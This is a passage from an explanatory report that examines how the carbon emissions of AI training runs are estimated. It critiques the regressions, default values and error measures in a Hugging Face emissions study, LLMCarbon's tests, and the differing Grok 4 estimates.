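Five people checked a sample of the results and settled unclear cases, such as extreme FLOP counts. The description of these checks gives no error rate for GPT-4o, and a single misreading can cause a large error. For a run on 64 GPUs, confusing GPU-hours with wall-clock hours changes the estimate 64-fold. Some model cards report emissions for a whole family of models, and assigning the combined emissions of all three Llama 3.1 sizes to the smallest would make its figure 27 times too high.

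Even the emissions field on Hugging Face, which should be in grams, needs checking. Agarwal and Chakraborti (2025), in *The Hidden AI Race*, also used GPT-4o to read model descriptions and found many entries where the field and the text had the same number but different units. If the text gives 5 kg and the field contains only a 5, the field is too low by a factor of 1,000. In such cases they kept the value from the text.

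Wang and colleagues then removed 1,411 repositories that contained copies, leaving 5,227. Many repositories hold a duplicate of another developer's model or a version compressed to run on smaller machines. Neither involves a new training run, so including them would count the original run's emissions again.

### Three disclosure tiers

Wang and colleagues sort the models by how much their developers disclosed.

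| Tier | What is known | Repositories | Share of estimated emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | Hardware, GPU-hours or total compute, in enough detail for a direct calculation | 742 | 33% |
| Partial | Enough to work out compute, but not the hardware or running time | 2,623 | 60% |
| Minimal | Only the parameter count, or nothing useful | 3,273 | 7% |

The repository counts add up to 6,638 models, the number before the researchers removed copies. Elsewhere the paper puts the rich tier at 606 models, which may be the count without copies. The emissions total seems to exclude copies, since its averages imply only about 5,200 models. It consists of 56,000 tonnes from foundation and individual models, at an average of 12 tonnes each, and 4,000 tonnes from fine-tuned models, at an average of 8 tonnes each.

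About 70% of the language-model repositories are in the minimal tier, compared with 10% of those for image and multimodal models. Estimating a language model's compute requires a token count that outsiders often cannot find, whereas the researchers fill in many of the missing settings of image models with standard values. The gap therefore may not mean that image developers are much more open.

### Default values

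If the chip is unknown, the study defaults to an A100 for GPUs and a TPU v3 for Google's chips. Both defaults overstate the energy used by newer chips. In the study's hardware table, a TPU v3 uses 4.3 picojoules per FLOP and a TPU v4 uses 1.8, so with the default, the estimate for a training run on TPU v4s is 2.4 times too high.

When an image model's settings are missing, the researchers use those of a well-known prototype of the same type. For vision transformers, the prototype is Google's ViT-Base, which has 12 layers and a width of 768. The common ViT-Large has 24 layers and a width of 1,024, and needs 3.5 times as much compute per image by the study's formula. If a ViT-Large configuration file lacked both settings, the estimate would be too low by a factor of 3.5.

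As a last resort, the researchers use averages. If they cannot calculate an image model's compute, they use the mean for its category. If a model in the minimal tier has no parameter count, they assign it the average emissions of comparable models. A few very large models can dominate such averages. For example, if nine models emit 1 tonne each and a tenth emits 91, the mean is 10 tonnes, which is ten times too high for nine of the ten. The total is still right if the undocumented models resemble the documented ones, but undocumented models are probably smaller, which would make the total too high.

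### The regression on compute

For models in the partial tier, Wang and colleagues use a regression, a statistical fit that predicts one quantity from others. They fitted it to the logarithms of emissions, compute and carbon intensity, which turns a formula made of multiplications into a straight line. Converted back, the result is:

E = C × F^0.83 × I^0.85 × chip factor

C is a constant. The chip factor is 1 for the A100 and its Chinese version, the A800, 0.44 for H100-class chips, and 1.88 for all other chips. A factor of 0.44 means 56% lower emissions than with the A100 for the same compute and grid.

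In the physical formula, the exponents on F and I are both 1, so ten times the compute causes ten times the emissions if everything else stays the same. With an exponent of 0.83, emissions rise only 6.8 times. The standard error, a measure of how much an estimate would vary between samples, is 0.034, so the exponent is five standard errors below 1 and chance is an unlikely explanation.

The next table compares the regression with the physical formula for A100s on a grid with the world average carbon intensity of 0.445 tonnes per MWh. The formula uses the study's values for power, utilisation, server overhead and PUE.

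| Compute (FLOP) | Regression | Physical formula | Regression ÷ formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.8 kg | 0.7 kg | 5.3 |
| 10²⁰ | 170 kg | 71 kg | 2.4 |
| 10²² | 7.8 t | 7.1 t | 1.1 |
| 10²⁴ | 360 t | 710 t | 0.5 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,400 t | 7,100 t | 0.3 |

The two methods agree near 2 × 10²² FLOP, but the regression gives higher values for smaller runs and lower values for larger ones. The difference affects the total because most emissions come from large runs.

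For Llama 3.1 405B, with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s and a carbon intensity of 0.41, the regression gives about 3,000 tonnes, a third of both the figure Meta disclosed and the result of the physical formula. The study's published estimate of 8,176 tonnes therefore cannot have come from the regression. If the developer of an equally large model did not name the chip, the study would use the A100 factor, which would raise the regression's estimate to about 6,800 tonnes. The error from assuming the wrong chip would then partly cancel the error from the low exponent.

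### Why the exponent is below 1

Larger runs tend to use newer chips, which need less energy per operation. Morand and colleagues found that more efficient chips are associated with higher energy use per training run, which is expected if developers buy them for their biggest models. This pattern would produce an exponent of 0.83 only if energy per FLOP fell by about a third for every tenfold increase in compute.

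The chip factors should remove much of this effect, but they divide all hardware into just three groups. The "other" group ranges from Google's TPU v2, at 10.7 picojoules per FLOP in the study's table, to AMD's MI300X, at 1.6. If the larger training runs in that group used the newer chips, the regression would attribute part of the improvement in chip efficiency to the size of the run.

Errors in the compute figures also lower the fitted exponent. Some models will appear at the top of the range because their compute is overstated, and their emissions will look low for that much compute. The reverse happens at the bottom, so the fitted line is flatter than the true one. If true compute typically varies by a factor of 30 around its middle value, random errors of about a factor of five are enough to lower an exponent of 1 to 0.83. A wrong token count can easily cause an error that large.

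A similar fit by Morand and colleagues supports both explanations. They divided each model's compute by the peak speed of its chip and compared the result with the reported GPU-hours. After excluding 19 of 119 models with implausible values, they found an exponent of 1.0, with a standard error of 0.01, and an average utilisation of about 27%. GPU-hours therefore rise in proportion to compute once the chip is accounted for and the worst data are removed. The fit probably looks better than it should, because Epoch AI had calculated some of the compute figures from the hardware and running time.

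### Emissions calculated from compute

Similarly, some of the emissions used to calibrate Wang and colleagues' regression are themselves estimates. The main text calls the emissions "observed", but the regression plot labels them "estimated". At most 486 of the 5,227 models disclosed their emissions, electricity or running time, but the rich tier has 606 models, so the researchers must have calculated emissions from compute for at least 120 of those.

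Those models cannot be used to test whether emissions follow compute, because their emissions were calculated by assuming that they do. They also cannot explain the low exponent, because an error in a model's compute changes its estimated emissions by the same proportion, which pulls the exponent towards 1. Including them makes the fit look tighter than independent measurements would.

The result for H100-class chips may also be circular. In the study's hardware table, an H100 uses 63% less energy per FLOP than an A100, and an H800 uses 53% less. The regression's estimate of 56% lower emissions falls between these two assumptions. Models with disclosed running times add some information, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 16% to 77% lower emissions.

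The regression's exponent on carbon intensity is 0.85, with a standard error of 0.36, so the data are compatible with 1. The exponent didn't need to be estimated, because emissions are electricity multiplied by carbon intensity, which makes it 1 by definition. Using 0.85 understates the difference between grids. The world average is 7.8 times as carbon-intensive as the French grid on which BLOOM trained, but the regression predicts emissions only 5.7 times as high.

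Anyone who knows a model's compute should therefore use the physical formula, with both exponents kept at 1. The calibration data are more useful for choosing each chip's typical power and utilisation.

### The regression on parameters

For the minimal tier, Wang and colleagues fitted emissions to the number of parameters, N, and found that they rise as N^1.45, so doubling a model's size multiplies the estimate by 2.7. The exponent is plausible as an average, because compute would rise in proportion to N if every model trained on the same amount of text, and as N² if the amount of text grew in proportion to model size. However, the paper's appendix on uncertainty describes this tier with a different rule, in which compute is proportional to N.

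The regression's predictions can be inaccurate even with a plausible exponent. The next table shows its predictions for the three sizes of Llama 3.1, at 0.41 tonnes per MWh.

| Model | Regression | Meta's figure | Meta ÷ regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 t | 420 t | 220 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45 t | 2,040 t | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 570 t | 8,930 t | 16 |

Meta's emissions figures rise 21-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the regression's estimates rise nearly 300-fold. A model's parameter count doesn't indicate how much text it was trained on.

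The study did not need the regression for these three models, because Meta disclosed their emissions. Many models in the minimal tier are probably small projects that used little compute, and the regression may do better for them. But the tier's low share of emissions, 7%, was itself estimated with the regression. That share is about 4,200 tonnes for nearly half of all the repositories. A single undocumented model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 8B would add 10% to that total.

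Carbon intensity has even less effect here than in the regression on compute. Its exponent is 0.34, so moving a run from the world-average grid to the French one divides carbon intensity by almost eight but only halves the estimate.

Agarwal and Chakraborti analysed other data from Hugging Face, covering 782 models with reported emissions, and found a coefficient of 0.874 on the logarithm of the parameter count. They do not state the base of the logarithm they used for emissions. The exponent is 0.87 if it was base 10 and 0.38 if it was the natural logarithm, both far below 1.45. Their regression also includes the number of updates to each repository, which may account for some of the effect of size.

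The choice of models could explain much of the disagreement. Castaño, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models*, found reported emissions for 1,417 of 170,464 models. More than 90% of the 1,417 came from AutoTrain, a Hugging Face tool that trains models and records their emissions automatically. The median was 4.69 grams. Data like these come from small fine-tuning jobs and are a poor guide to large training runs.

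Castaño and colleagues also compiled a cleaner set of about 50 models from other sources. The correlation between the logarithms of size and emissions was 0.56, so size accounted for about 31% of the variation.

### From logarithms back to tonnes

Both regressions predict the logarithm of emissions, and converting the prediction back to tonnes creates another error. Suppose three models used the same compute but emitted 1, 10 and 100 tonnes. The average of the logarithms corresponds to 10 tonnes, so the regression predicts 10 tonnes for each model and 30 in total, while the actual total is 111.

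The converted prediction is a median, so half of similar models emit more and half emit less. It is a reasonable guess for one model, but a sum of medians understates the total because models above the median can exceed it by much more than the others fall below it. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the predictions by a factor calculated from the errors in the calibration data. Wang and colleagues' published conversion does not include this factor.

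The size of the correction depends on how widely models scatter around the line, which the study does not report. If about two-thirds of models fall within a factor of 2.7 of the prediction and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true total is 1.65 times the sum of the predictions. This correction would raise the partial tier's emissions from 36,000 to 59,000 tonnes and the study's total from 60,000 to about 83,000 tonnes.

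That example may overstate the problem. Some of the scatter comes from errors in the calibration data rather than real differences between models, and that part calls for a smaller correction. It is also unclear how much of the tier's total comes from the regression, because the uncertainty appendix describes a direct multiplication for the same models.

### The total for Hugging Face

Wang and colleagues estimate that training the 5,227 models emitted about 60,000 tonnes, plus or minus 24,000. The version of the abstract on the research group's website gives 58,000. Foundation and individual models account for over 90% of the total. Llama 3.1 405B contributes 14%, and replacing its estimate with the one from the regression on compute would lower the total by about 5,000 tonnes.

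Models from American developers account for 23,000 tonnes and those from Chinese developers for 20,000, together more than 70% of the total. The paper presents these figures as emissions by region, but the researchers had to infer the region of nearly every model from its developer, so the figures are better evidence of who trained the models than of where the electricity was generated.

Annual emissions rose from about 450 tonnes in 2020–21 to more than 40,000 in 2024–25. The increase is far too large to be explained by the default values, but they may distort its size. Because H100s became common during this period, assigning A100s to recent models with unknown hardware overstates their emissions. The regression's low exponent understates emissions for the largest of these models.

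Some biases raise the total and others lower it, so it could be too high or too low for the models it covers. The total leaves out closed models, less popular repositories and all the experiments that did not lead to a released model, so it is a lower bound only for a wider group that includes them.

### Asking the developers

Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia surveyed authors to get the missing facts, but few replied despite several reminders. The replies covered 95 models for five tasks, including image classification and machine translation. Training times ranged from 15 minutes to more than 400,000 chip-hours, with a median of 72 chip-hours.

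The 95 models emitted about 253 tonnes in total, an average of 2.7 tonnes each. The average in the Hugging Face study is 11.5 tonnes. We can't learn much about either method from this difference because the samples are too different. The survey covers papers published up to 2021, while the Hugging Face total comes mostly from later models.

The survey also reports that average emissions rose from 487 tonnes per model in 2015–16 to 2,020 tonnes in 2020–22. Neither average is possible if all 95 models together emitted 253 tonnes, so the unit is probably kilograms.

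Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia used reported running times, so they didn't have to guess compute, utilisation or lost time. This makes their survey's figure for each model more reliable than most in the Hugging Face study. But they still had to assume the power draw, and they used each chip's rated power without adding anything for the rest of the server or for cooling. With the Hugging Face study's server allowances and a PUE of 1.2, their total would be about 400 tonnes instead of 253.

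## How accurate are the estimates, and how should their uncertainty be stated?

A convincing test of an emissions estimate would compare it with metered electricity and use only inputs available to outsiders. Neither of the two main published tests of the compute method does both.

### LLMCarbon's five models

Faiz and colleagues tested LLMCarbon, their tool for predicting a language model's emissions before training, on five models with published emissions. The largest error was 8.2%.

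| Model | Published emissions | Prediction | Error in emissions | Error in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 552.1 t | 553.9 t | +0.3% | +0.3% |
| Switch Transformer | 59.1 t | 63.9 t | +8.2% | +8.2% |
| T5 | 46.7 t | 45.7 t | −2.2% | −19% |
| XLM | 39 t | 37.6 t | −3.5% | −3.3% |
| GShard | 4.3 t | 4.5 t | +3.8% | +3.8% |

The last column compares the 6ND rule's result with the compute listed for each model. For four of the five, the error in emissions is almost the same as the error in compute, because Faiz and colleagues took power, chip speed, PUE and carbon intensity from the papers that published the emissions and predicted only compute.

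For GPT-3, the inputs that Patterson and colleagues published, including measured power and chip speed, already give 552 tonnes. Replacing their 314 × 10²¹ FLOP with the 6ND rule's 315 × 10²¹ gives 553.9 tonnes, which is LLMCarbon's prediction.

The test therefore supports the 6ND rule for models with known parameters and tokens, but not the rest of the calculation. An outsider would not have known that GPT-3's chips averaged 24.6 trillion FLOP/s. Assuming the 47% utilisation that Faiz and colleagues cite for a well-configured run of this size would have given an estimate of about 232 tonnes, which is 58% too low.

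The predictions also don't follow from the equations printed in the paper, which multiply each device's peak power by its utilisation. With the chips' rated power, those equations give 99 tonnes for GPT-3 and 7 for XLM. The equations also include CPUs and memory, but these could not plausibly account for the missing 453 and 32 tonnes.

Even the accuracy of the compute prediction depended on a favorable choice of parameter count for the mixture-of-experts models. For Switch Transformer, Faiz and colleagues used a base model of 7.41 billion parameters. Patterson and colleagues' table lists 0.10% of the model's 1.5 trillion parameters, or about 1.5 billion, as active for each token. Using 1.5 billion in the 6ND rule would have given less than a quarter of the published compute.

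T5 is the only model in the table whose listed inputs don't reproduce the tool's estimate. They give about 38 tonnes, not 45.7, so the tool must have used some other adjustment.

Faiz and colleagues also report that an older tool, the ML Emissions Calculator, overestimated emissions for the same five models by 69–132%. They blame its assumption that chips always run at peak speed and power. That assumption can't explain the 955 tonnes they report as the tool's estimate for GPT-3, because 10,000 V100s running for 14.8 days at their rated 300 watts would have emitted only 457 tonnes on the same grid, before data-centre overhead.

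Patterson and colleagues got better results from the same calculator, the ML Emissions Calculator. They tested it and another calculator, Green Algorithms, on the runs in their own paper, for which they had measured power and, for Google's models, knew the actual data centre. The ML Emissions Calculator's estimates were 0.53 to 1.64 times the published values, and Green Algorithms' were 0.91 to 2.42 times. Both calculators start from running time, so estimates can be this far off even when nobody has to guess compute or utilisation.

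### The 292 models with disclosed emissions

Wang and colleagues compared their estimates with the emissions that developers disclosed for 292 models on Hugging Face. They measured relative error, which is the absolute difference between the estimate and the disclosed value, divided by the disclosed value. For example, if a developer disclosed 100 tonnes and the estimate was 130, the relative error is 0.3.

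The median relative error was 0.32 and the mean was 0.42. About 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the disclosed value, and 82% were within a factor of three.

These results exclude the models with the largest 5% and smallest 5% of errors. That leaves the central 90%, though the paper calls it the central 95%. Including the excluded models would probably lower the share of estimates within a factor of two only slightly, to about 72%. It could raise the mean error much more, because a few extreme overestimates can dominate a mean.

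The paper lists 14 individual models as examples, including these:

| Model | Estimated | Disclosed | Estimated ÷ disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 25 t | 24.7 t | 1.01 |
| Llama 2 70B | 327 t | 291 t | 1.12 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 17 t | 15 t | 1.13 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,010 t | 1,900 t | 0.53 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 13 t | 19 t | 0.68 |
| BioCLIP | 0.20 t | 0.13 t | 1.54 |
| OLMoE | 30 t | 18 t | 1.67 |

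All 14 examples are within a factor of two, and their median relative error is 0.16, half that of the full test. They therefore make the method look more accurate than it was overall.

Errors also partly cancel when the estimates for several models are added together. For the three sizes of Llama 2, the estimates were 6% too high, 16% too low and 12% too high, but their total of 412 tonnes was only 7% above the disclosed 384 tonnes.

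The test's 292 comparisons are not all independent. Two versions of Stable Diffusion have the same estimate (13 tonnes) and the same disclosed value (11.25 tonnes). The sample also includes many variants of Llama and CodeLlama, and a wrong assumption about one model would probably affect the estimates for related models too.

Wang and colleagues had already removed 46 disclosures as unreliable or implausible. If they judged some of these against their own expectations, they may have removed cases where the estimate was wrong.

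### What the disclosed figures are worth

Most disclosed emissions figures are themselves calculated rather than measured. Meta's figures for Llama 2, for example, leave out cooling and the power used by server parts other than the GPUs. An estimate that correctly included these would appear less accurate when compared with Meta's figures than one that left them out.

The near-perfect match for BLOOM has a similar weakness. The published figure of 24.7 tonnes covers only the GPUs. Wang and colleagues' usual allowances for servers and cooling would have raised their estimate to about 39 tonnes, so they must have left those allowances out or used other inputs that offset them.

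Many smaller disclosures come from software that runs alongside the training program. Hugging Face's emissions field relies on CodeCarbon, which repeatedly reads the processors' power draw and adds up the energy. Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, checked CodeCarbon against a physical meter between a workstation and its wall socket. A program read the meter's display from photographs that a camera took at the start and end of each experiment.

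Fischer ran 30 image classifiers and 20 language models on the workstation. CodeCarbon underestimated the power use of every model run on the GPU, because the software cannot detect losses in the power supply or the electricity used by fans and other parts. The ML Emissions Calculator assumed a constant 300 watts. This was too high for the smallest models and too low for the largest, which drew up to 534 watts. Both tools had errors of up to about 40%.

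The experiment tested already-trained models on one machine, so the errors may differ for training on large servers. If CodeCarbon's readings are also too low on those servers, they distort the test of Wang and colleagues' method. For example, if a disclosed figure is 40% too low, a perfectly accurate estimate looks 67% too high.

### Hiding what is known

Wang and colleagues tested their fallback methods by hiding information they already had. They sampled 70% of the models in the rich disclosure tier, excluding those with trivial emissions. They then re-estimated each model's emissions with either the regression on compute or the one on parameters.

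| Information kept | Models | Median relative error | 90th percentile | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, carbon intensity and chip family | 312 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 62 t |
| Parameters, carbon intensity and chip family | 123 | 0.99 | 1.92 | 111 t |

Estimates were clearly more accurate when the compute was known. Half of them were then within 57% of the original value, whereas half missed by about 99% or more when only the parameter count was known.

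The paper describes the 90th-percentile errors too favourably. It presents a relative error of 1.20 as a difference of about 1.2 times, but an overestimate with that error is 2.2 times the original value. For the regression on parameters, it describes an error of 1.92 as "within ~2×", but an overestimate with that error is 2.9 times the original value.

The average miss of 62 tonnes also looks large, since models in the rich tier emitted about 33 tonnes each on average. Llama 3.1 405B alone may account for much of it. The regression on compute gives about 3,000 tonnes for that model instead of the disclosed 8,930, which adds 19 tonnes to the average miss across 312 models.

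Real cases are harder than the masked ones because the experiment kept the chip family, which developers of models in the partial tier usually haven't disclosed, and the carbon intensity, which outsiders normally have to infer. Wang and colleagues also fitted the regressions to models in the rich tier and don't report refitting them without the masked models. The regressions may therefore have been tested on data they were fitted to, which would make them look more accurate than they are.

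### Why relative error misleads

The relative error of an underestimate can't exceed 1, because an estimate of emissions can't be below zero, but the relative error of an overestimate has no upper limit. The table shows four estimates for a model whose training emitted 100 tonnes.

| Estimate | Relative error | Wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 t | 0.99 | 100 |
| 50 t | 0.50 | 2 |
| 200 t | 1.00 | 2 |
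| 300 t | 2.00 | 3 |

If a training run emitted 100 tonnes, an estimate of 1 tonne would have a relative error of 99%, slightly better than the 100% error of an estimate of 200 tonnes. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) points out that always forecasting zero gives an error of 100%, which can be lower than the error of a genuine forecast. Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection and model estimation*, found that choosing between methods by their average percentage error systematically favours methods that predict too little.

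The regression on parameters has a median relative error of 0.99, about what an estimator would get by guessing almost zero for every model. That guess would have a much lower 90th percentile error, 1.00 instead of 1.92. The regression's estimate for Llama 3.1 8B is too low by a factor of 220, yet its relative error is only 0.995, because an underestimate's relative error can't exceed 1.

The regression may still be more useful than guessing zero. A median relative error of 0.99 could also come from estimates nearly twice the original values, and the published results don't distinguish overestimates from underestimates.

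In the test on 292 models, some estimates must have been too low by more than a factor of three. The test found that 18% of estimates were off by more than that factor in either direction. If all of these had been too high, each would have had a relative error above 2, and together they would have contributed at least 0.36 to the mean relative error. The median was 0.32, so at least another 32% of the models had errors of 0.32 or more, which would have added a further 0.10. The mean would then have been at least 0.46, but it was 0.42.

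The bias towards low estimates could also lead researchers to choose the wrong formula. Wang and colleagues' Equation 4 leaves out utilisation, which understates accelerator energy by a factor of 2.2 to 5, a relative error of 0.55 to 0.80. A formula that overstated energy by a factor of 2.2 would look worse because its relative error would be 1.2.

A better measure is the logarithm of the estimate divided by the true value:

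log ratio = ln(estimate / true value)

An estimate twice as high as the true value has a log ratio of 0.69, and one half as high has −0.69. The two misses therefore count equally. Morley, Brito and Welling, in *Measures of Model Performance Based On the Log Accuracy Ratio*, recommend taking the median size of the log ratios, ignoring their signs, and converting it back to a percentage:

typical error = 100 × (e^median − 1)

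This measure is called median symmetric accuracy. A result of 100% means that half of the estimates are within a factor of two of the true value, in either direction. The median also keeps one bad value from dominating the result.

The log ratio and relative error rank two of Wang and colleagues' examples differently. The estimate for OLMoE has a larger relative error than the one for Llama 3 70B (0.67 against 0.47), but the Llama 3 70B estimate is wrong by a larger factor (1.9 against 1.7).

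For all 14 examples, the median symmetric accuracy is 16%. The estimates are only about 4% too high on average, based on the mean of the signed log ratios. Patterson and colleagues summarised the two calculators in the same way, using the geometric mean of the ratios, which was 0.92 for the ML Emissions Calculator and 1.48 for Green Algorithms. Green Algorithms therefore tended to overestimate by about half.

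The log ratio gives a small classifier the same weight as Llama 3.1 405B. That works for judging how accurate a method is on a typical model. But a study's total emissions depend mostly on the largest models, so judging the total also requires a comparison in tonnes.

### Combining the errors of several inputs

If the inputs to a multiplication have small, independent errors, the relative error of the result is approximately:

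ΔE / E ≈ √[(Δx₁ / x₁)² + (Δx₂ / x₂)² + …]

Each x is one input and Δx is its error. The errors are added as squares because they are unlikely to all be in the same direction. For example, errors of 30% and 10% combine to 32% rather than 40%. Reducing the largest error therefore lowers the total error far more than reducing a small one.

Wang and colleagues assume these ranges for their inputs:

| Input | Assumed error |
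|---|---|
| Compute, if known or recoverable | 5–15% |
| Compute, if estimated from parameters alone | 60–80% |
| Accelerator power | 5–10% |
| Utilisation | 10–25% |
| Runtime factor A | 10–20% |
| Grid carbon intensity | 10–20% |

The range for power agrees with measurements by Patterson and colleagues, who found that average power per chip had a standard deviation of 2–11% across different models on the same type of chip.

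With the assumed errors, the formula gives a combined error of 19–42% when compute is known and 63–89% when only the parameters are known. Wang and colleagues publish wider ranges, ±40–70% for the partial tier and ±90–150% for the minimal tier, and say they follow from the same inputs. The formula doesn't produce these wider ranges from those inputs, although they are closer to the results of the masking experiment.

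The uncertainty formula becomes unreliable when errors are large. For example, an estimate of 100 tonnes ±120% runs from −20 to 220 tonnes, but emissions can't be negative. Equal errors in utilisation in opposite directions also have unequal effects, because the emissions formula divides by utilisation. True emissions are double the estimate if utilisation is half the assumed value, but only a third lower if it is 50% higher.

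*Uncertainty analysis in National Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Ezcurra, 2025), a United Nations training course for governments, recommends a different notation for large uncertainties. A range of 50 to 200 tonnes around an estimate of 100 is "a factor of 2", meaning from half the estimate to double it. The range should normally be a 95% confidence interval. Wang and colleagues don't say what level of confidence their ranges represent. If the errors in the table are standard deviations, the 95% ranges would be about twice as wide.

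The formula also assumes independent errors. The GHG Management Institute, which trains people in carbon accounting, notes that the method can't easily handle correlated data. For example, an estimator who assumes the wrong chip gets the power, peak speed and utilisation wrong together, so it is safer to treat energy per FLOP as one input with one error.

Shared errors matter even more when estimates are added together. Suppose a study covers 100 models that each emitted about 100 tonnes, and each estimate has an error of 55%. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel and the total is uncertain by 5.5%. If they all come from one wrong assumption, such as an incorrect PUE, none cancel and the total is uncertain by 55%.

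For their total of 60,000 tonnes, Wang and colleagues averaged the errors of the three tiers, weighted by each tier's share of emissions:

0.33 × 10% + 0.60 × 55% + 0.07 × 120% = 45%

Rounding this down to 40% gives the published ±24,000 tonnes, while 45% would give ±27,000. Adding the errors this way treats them as fully shared, both within and between tiers. This cautious assumption is sensible for a study that applies the same defaults to thousands of models.

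Such ranges don't cover mistakes in the method. Ezcurra warns that statistical analysis can miss omissions, double counting and an incomplete understanding of the process. A 40% margin would not have covered the 88-fold error in the 2019 estimate for Google's architecture search, and it can't cover the omission of utilisation from Equation 4.

### Which input matters most

Wang and colleagues also estimated how much each input contributes to the uncertainty. They randomly varied compute by 30%, hardware and data-centre factors by 20%, and grid carbon intensity by 10%. Compute accounted for 66% of the resulting variance, hardware and data-centre factors for 27%, and grid carbon intensity for 7%. They concluded that compute is the main source of uncertainty.

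The three chosen percentages almost entirely determine the result. The squares of 30, 20 and 10 are 900, 400 and 100, and dividing each by their sum gives 64%, 29% and 7%, so the simulation would have produced nearly the same shares for any set of models.

The result depends on the assumed errors, so the next table repeats the calculation with two other sets. The first uses the highest errors that Wang and colleagues list for models with known compute, which are 15% for compute, 34% for power, utilisation and A combined, and 20% for the grid. The second keeps their 30% and 20% but raises the grid error to 50% to represent an unknown region.

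| Source of uncertainty | Published share | Squares of 30, 20 and 10 | Highest listed errors, compute known | Unknown region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 66% | 64% | 13% | 24% |
| Hardware and data centre | 27% | 29% | 64% | 11% |
| Grid | 7% | 7% | 23% | 66% |

An error of 50% is realistic when the training region is unknown. For T5, Meena, Switch Transformer, OPT and GShard, all from American developers, the US average carbon intensity typically differed from the actual value by a factor of about 1.6. This can happen when a developer trains a model abroad, as Google did with T5 in Taiwan. Few developers disclose the training region, so an error of 10% is realistic for very few models.

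### A worked range for one model

Suppose an American developer releases a dense language model with 70 billion parameters. The developer reports training it on 15 trillion tokens using H100s, but publishes nothing about the running time, electricity or site.

The 6ND rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 2.0 picojoules per FLOP, a value that fits recent H100 runs and already includes lost time, the GPUs use 3,500 MWh. A server overhead of 1.5 and a PUE of 1.2 raise this to 6,300 MWh. At a US average of 0.385 kg per kWh, the central estimate is about 2,400 tonnes.

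For the range, each input can follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. Such an input can never be negative, and it is as likely to be twice the central value as half of it. If f is the factor that covers 95% of the possible values on either side, the factors combine as:

ln f = √[(ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + …]

The factors below are judgements based on the spread of published values.

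| Input | Central value | 95% factor | (ln f)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.15 | 0.020 |
| Energy per FLOP | 2.0 pJ | 1.5 | 0.164 |
| Server overhead | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.033 |
| PUE | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.009 |
| Carbon intensity | 0.385 kg per kWh | 2.5 | 0.840 |
| **Emissions** | **2,400 t** | **2.8** | **1.066** |

The square root of 1.066 is 1.03, and e raised to that power is 2.8. Dividing and multiplying the central estimate by 2.8 gives a 95% range of about 860 to 6,800 tonnes. Carbon intensity accounts for nearly 80% of the uncertainty, so knowing the region where the model was trained would narrow the range more than any other disclosure.

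| What is known | 95% factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, chip and region | 1.6 | 1,500–4,000 t |
| Compute and chip | 2.8 | 860–6,800 t |
| Chip, with compute estimated by others | 5.3 | 460–13,000 t |

The first row assumes that the region's carbon intensity is also 0.385 and is accurate within a factor of 1.15. The last row uses Epoch AI's range for a "Confident" compute figure, a factor of three at 90% confidence or about 3.7 at 95%.

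These ranges assume that errors in the inputs are independent. If all five inputs were at the unfavourable end, the result would be wrong by a factor of 5.7 instead of 2.8. The upper end of the range is probably too high, because it allows for a grid that emits 0.96 kg per kWh, well above even the 0.737 given for Iowa in 2019.

The central value of 2,400 tonnes is a median. Anyone adding up estimates for many models should use the mean instead, which is about 2,800 tonnes here.

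Monte Carlo simulation is better when a log-normal curve doesn't fit an input. It repeats the calculation thousands of times with values drawn at random from each input's distribution. The GHG Management Institute notes that this method works for distributions of any shape and for correlated inputs.

For example, the developer might have only two possible sites, one in Oregon at 0.12 kg per kWh and one in Iowa at 0.737. Using the 6,300 MWh would then emit about 760 tonnes in Oregon or 4,600 in Iowa, before allowing for the other errors. Publishing both results would be better than publishing the 2,400 tonnes between them, which neither site would be likely to produce.

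## Why do estimates for closed models differ, and can the method forecast future runs?

Developers sell access to closed models without releasing the models themselves. Outsiders usually have to infer even the running time or the compute from company statements and press reports, and published estimates for the same model can differ several-fold. Working backwards from a published total often shows which assumptions produced it.

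### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it emitted about 154,000 tonnes, while Stanford HAI gives 72,816. Epoch AI publishes its steps:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 246 million H100-hours × 0.7 kW (rated power) | 172 GWh |
| × 2.03 for other computing hardware | 350 GWh |
| × 1.2 for PUE | 420 GWh |
| × 0.75 for average power as a share of peak | 315 GWh |
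| × 0.49 kg per kWh for gas generation | 154,000 t |

Epoch AI rounds the electricity to 310 GWh and the emissions to 150,000 tonnes in its summary.

Stanford HAI gives no calculation with its figure, but it probably multiplied Epoch AI's chip-hours by a constant. Dividing 72,816 tonnes by Epoch AI's 246 million hours gives exactly 0.296 kg per H100-hour. At that rate, the 59,200 tonnes Stanford HAI lists for Grok 3, the previous model, corresponds to exactly 200 million hours. Two exact results are unlikely to be a coincidence, especially since Stanford HAI says it draws on Epoch AI's data for individual models.

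Two inferred explanations fit the constant of 0.296 kg per GPU-hour equally well. It could be the H100's rated 700 watts multiplied by 0.423 kg per kWh, with nothing added for servers or cooling. It could also come from applying the method in *LLaMA* to 700 watts, since that paper's PUE of 1.1 and US average carbon intensity of 0.385 kg per kWh give the same figure after rounding.

| Per H100-hour | Epoch AI | Stanford HAI (inferred) |
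|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.28 kWh | 0.70–0.77 kWh |
| Carbon intensity | 0.49 kg per kWh | 0.385–0.42 kg per kWh |
| Emissions | 0.627 kg | 0.296 kg |

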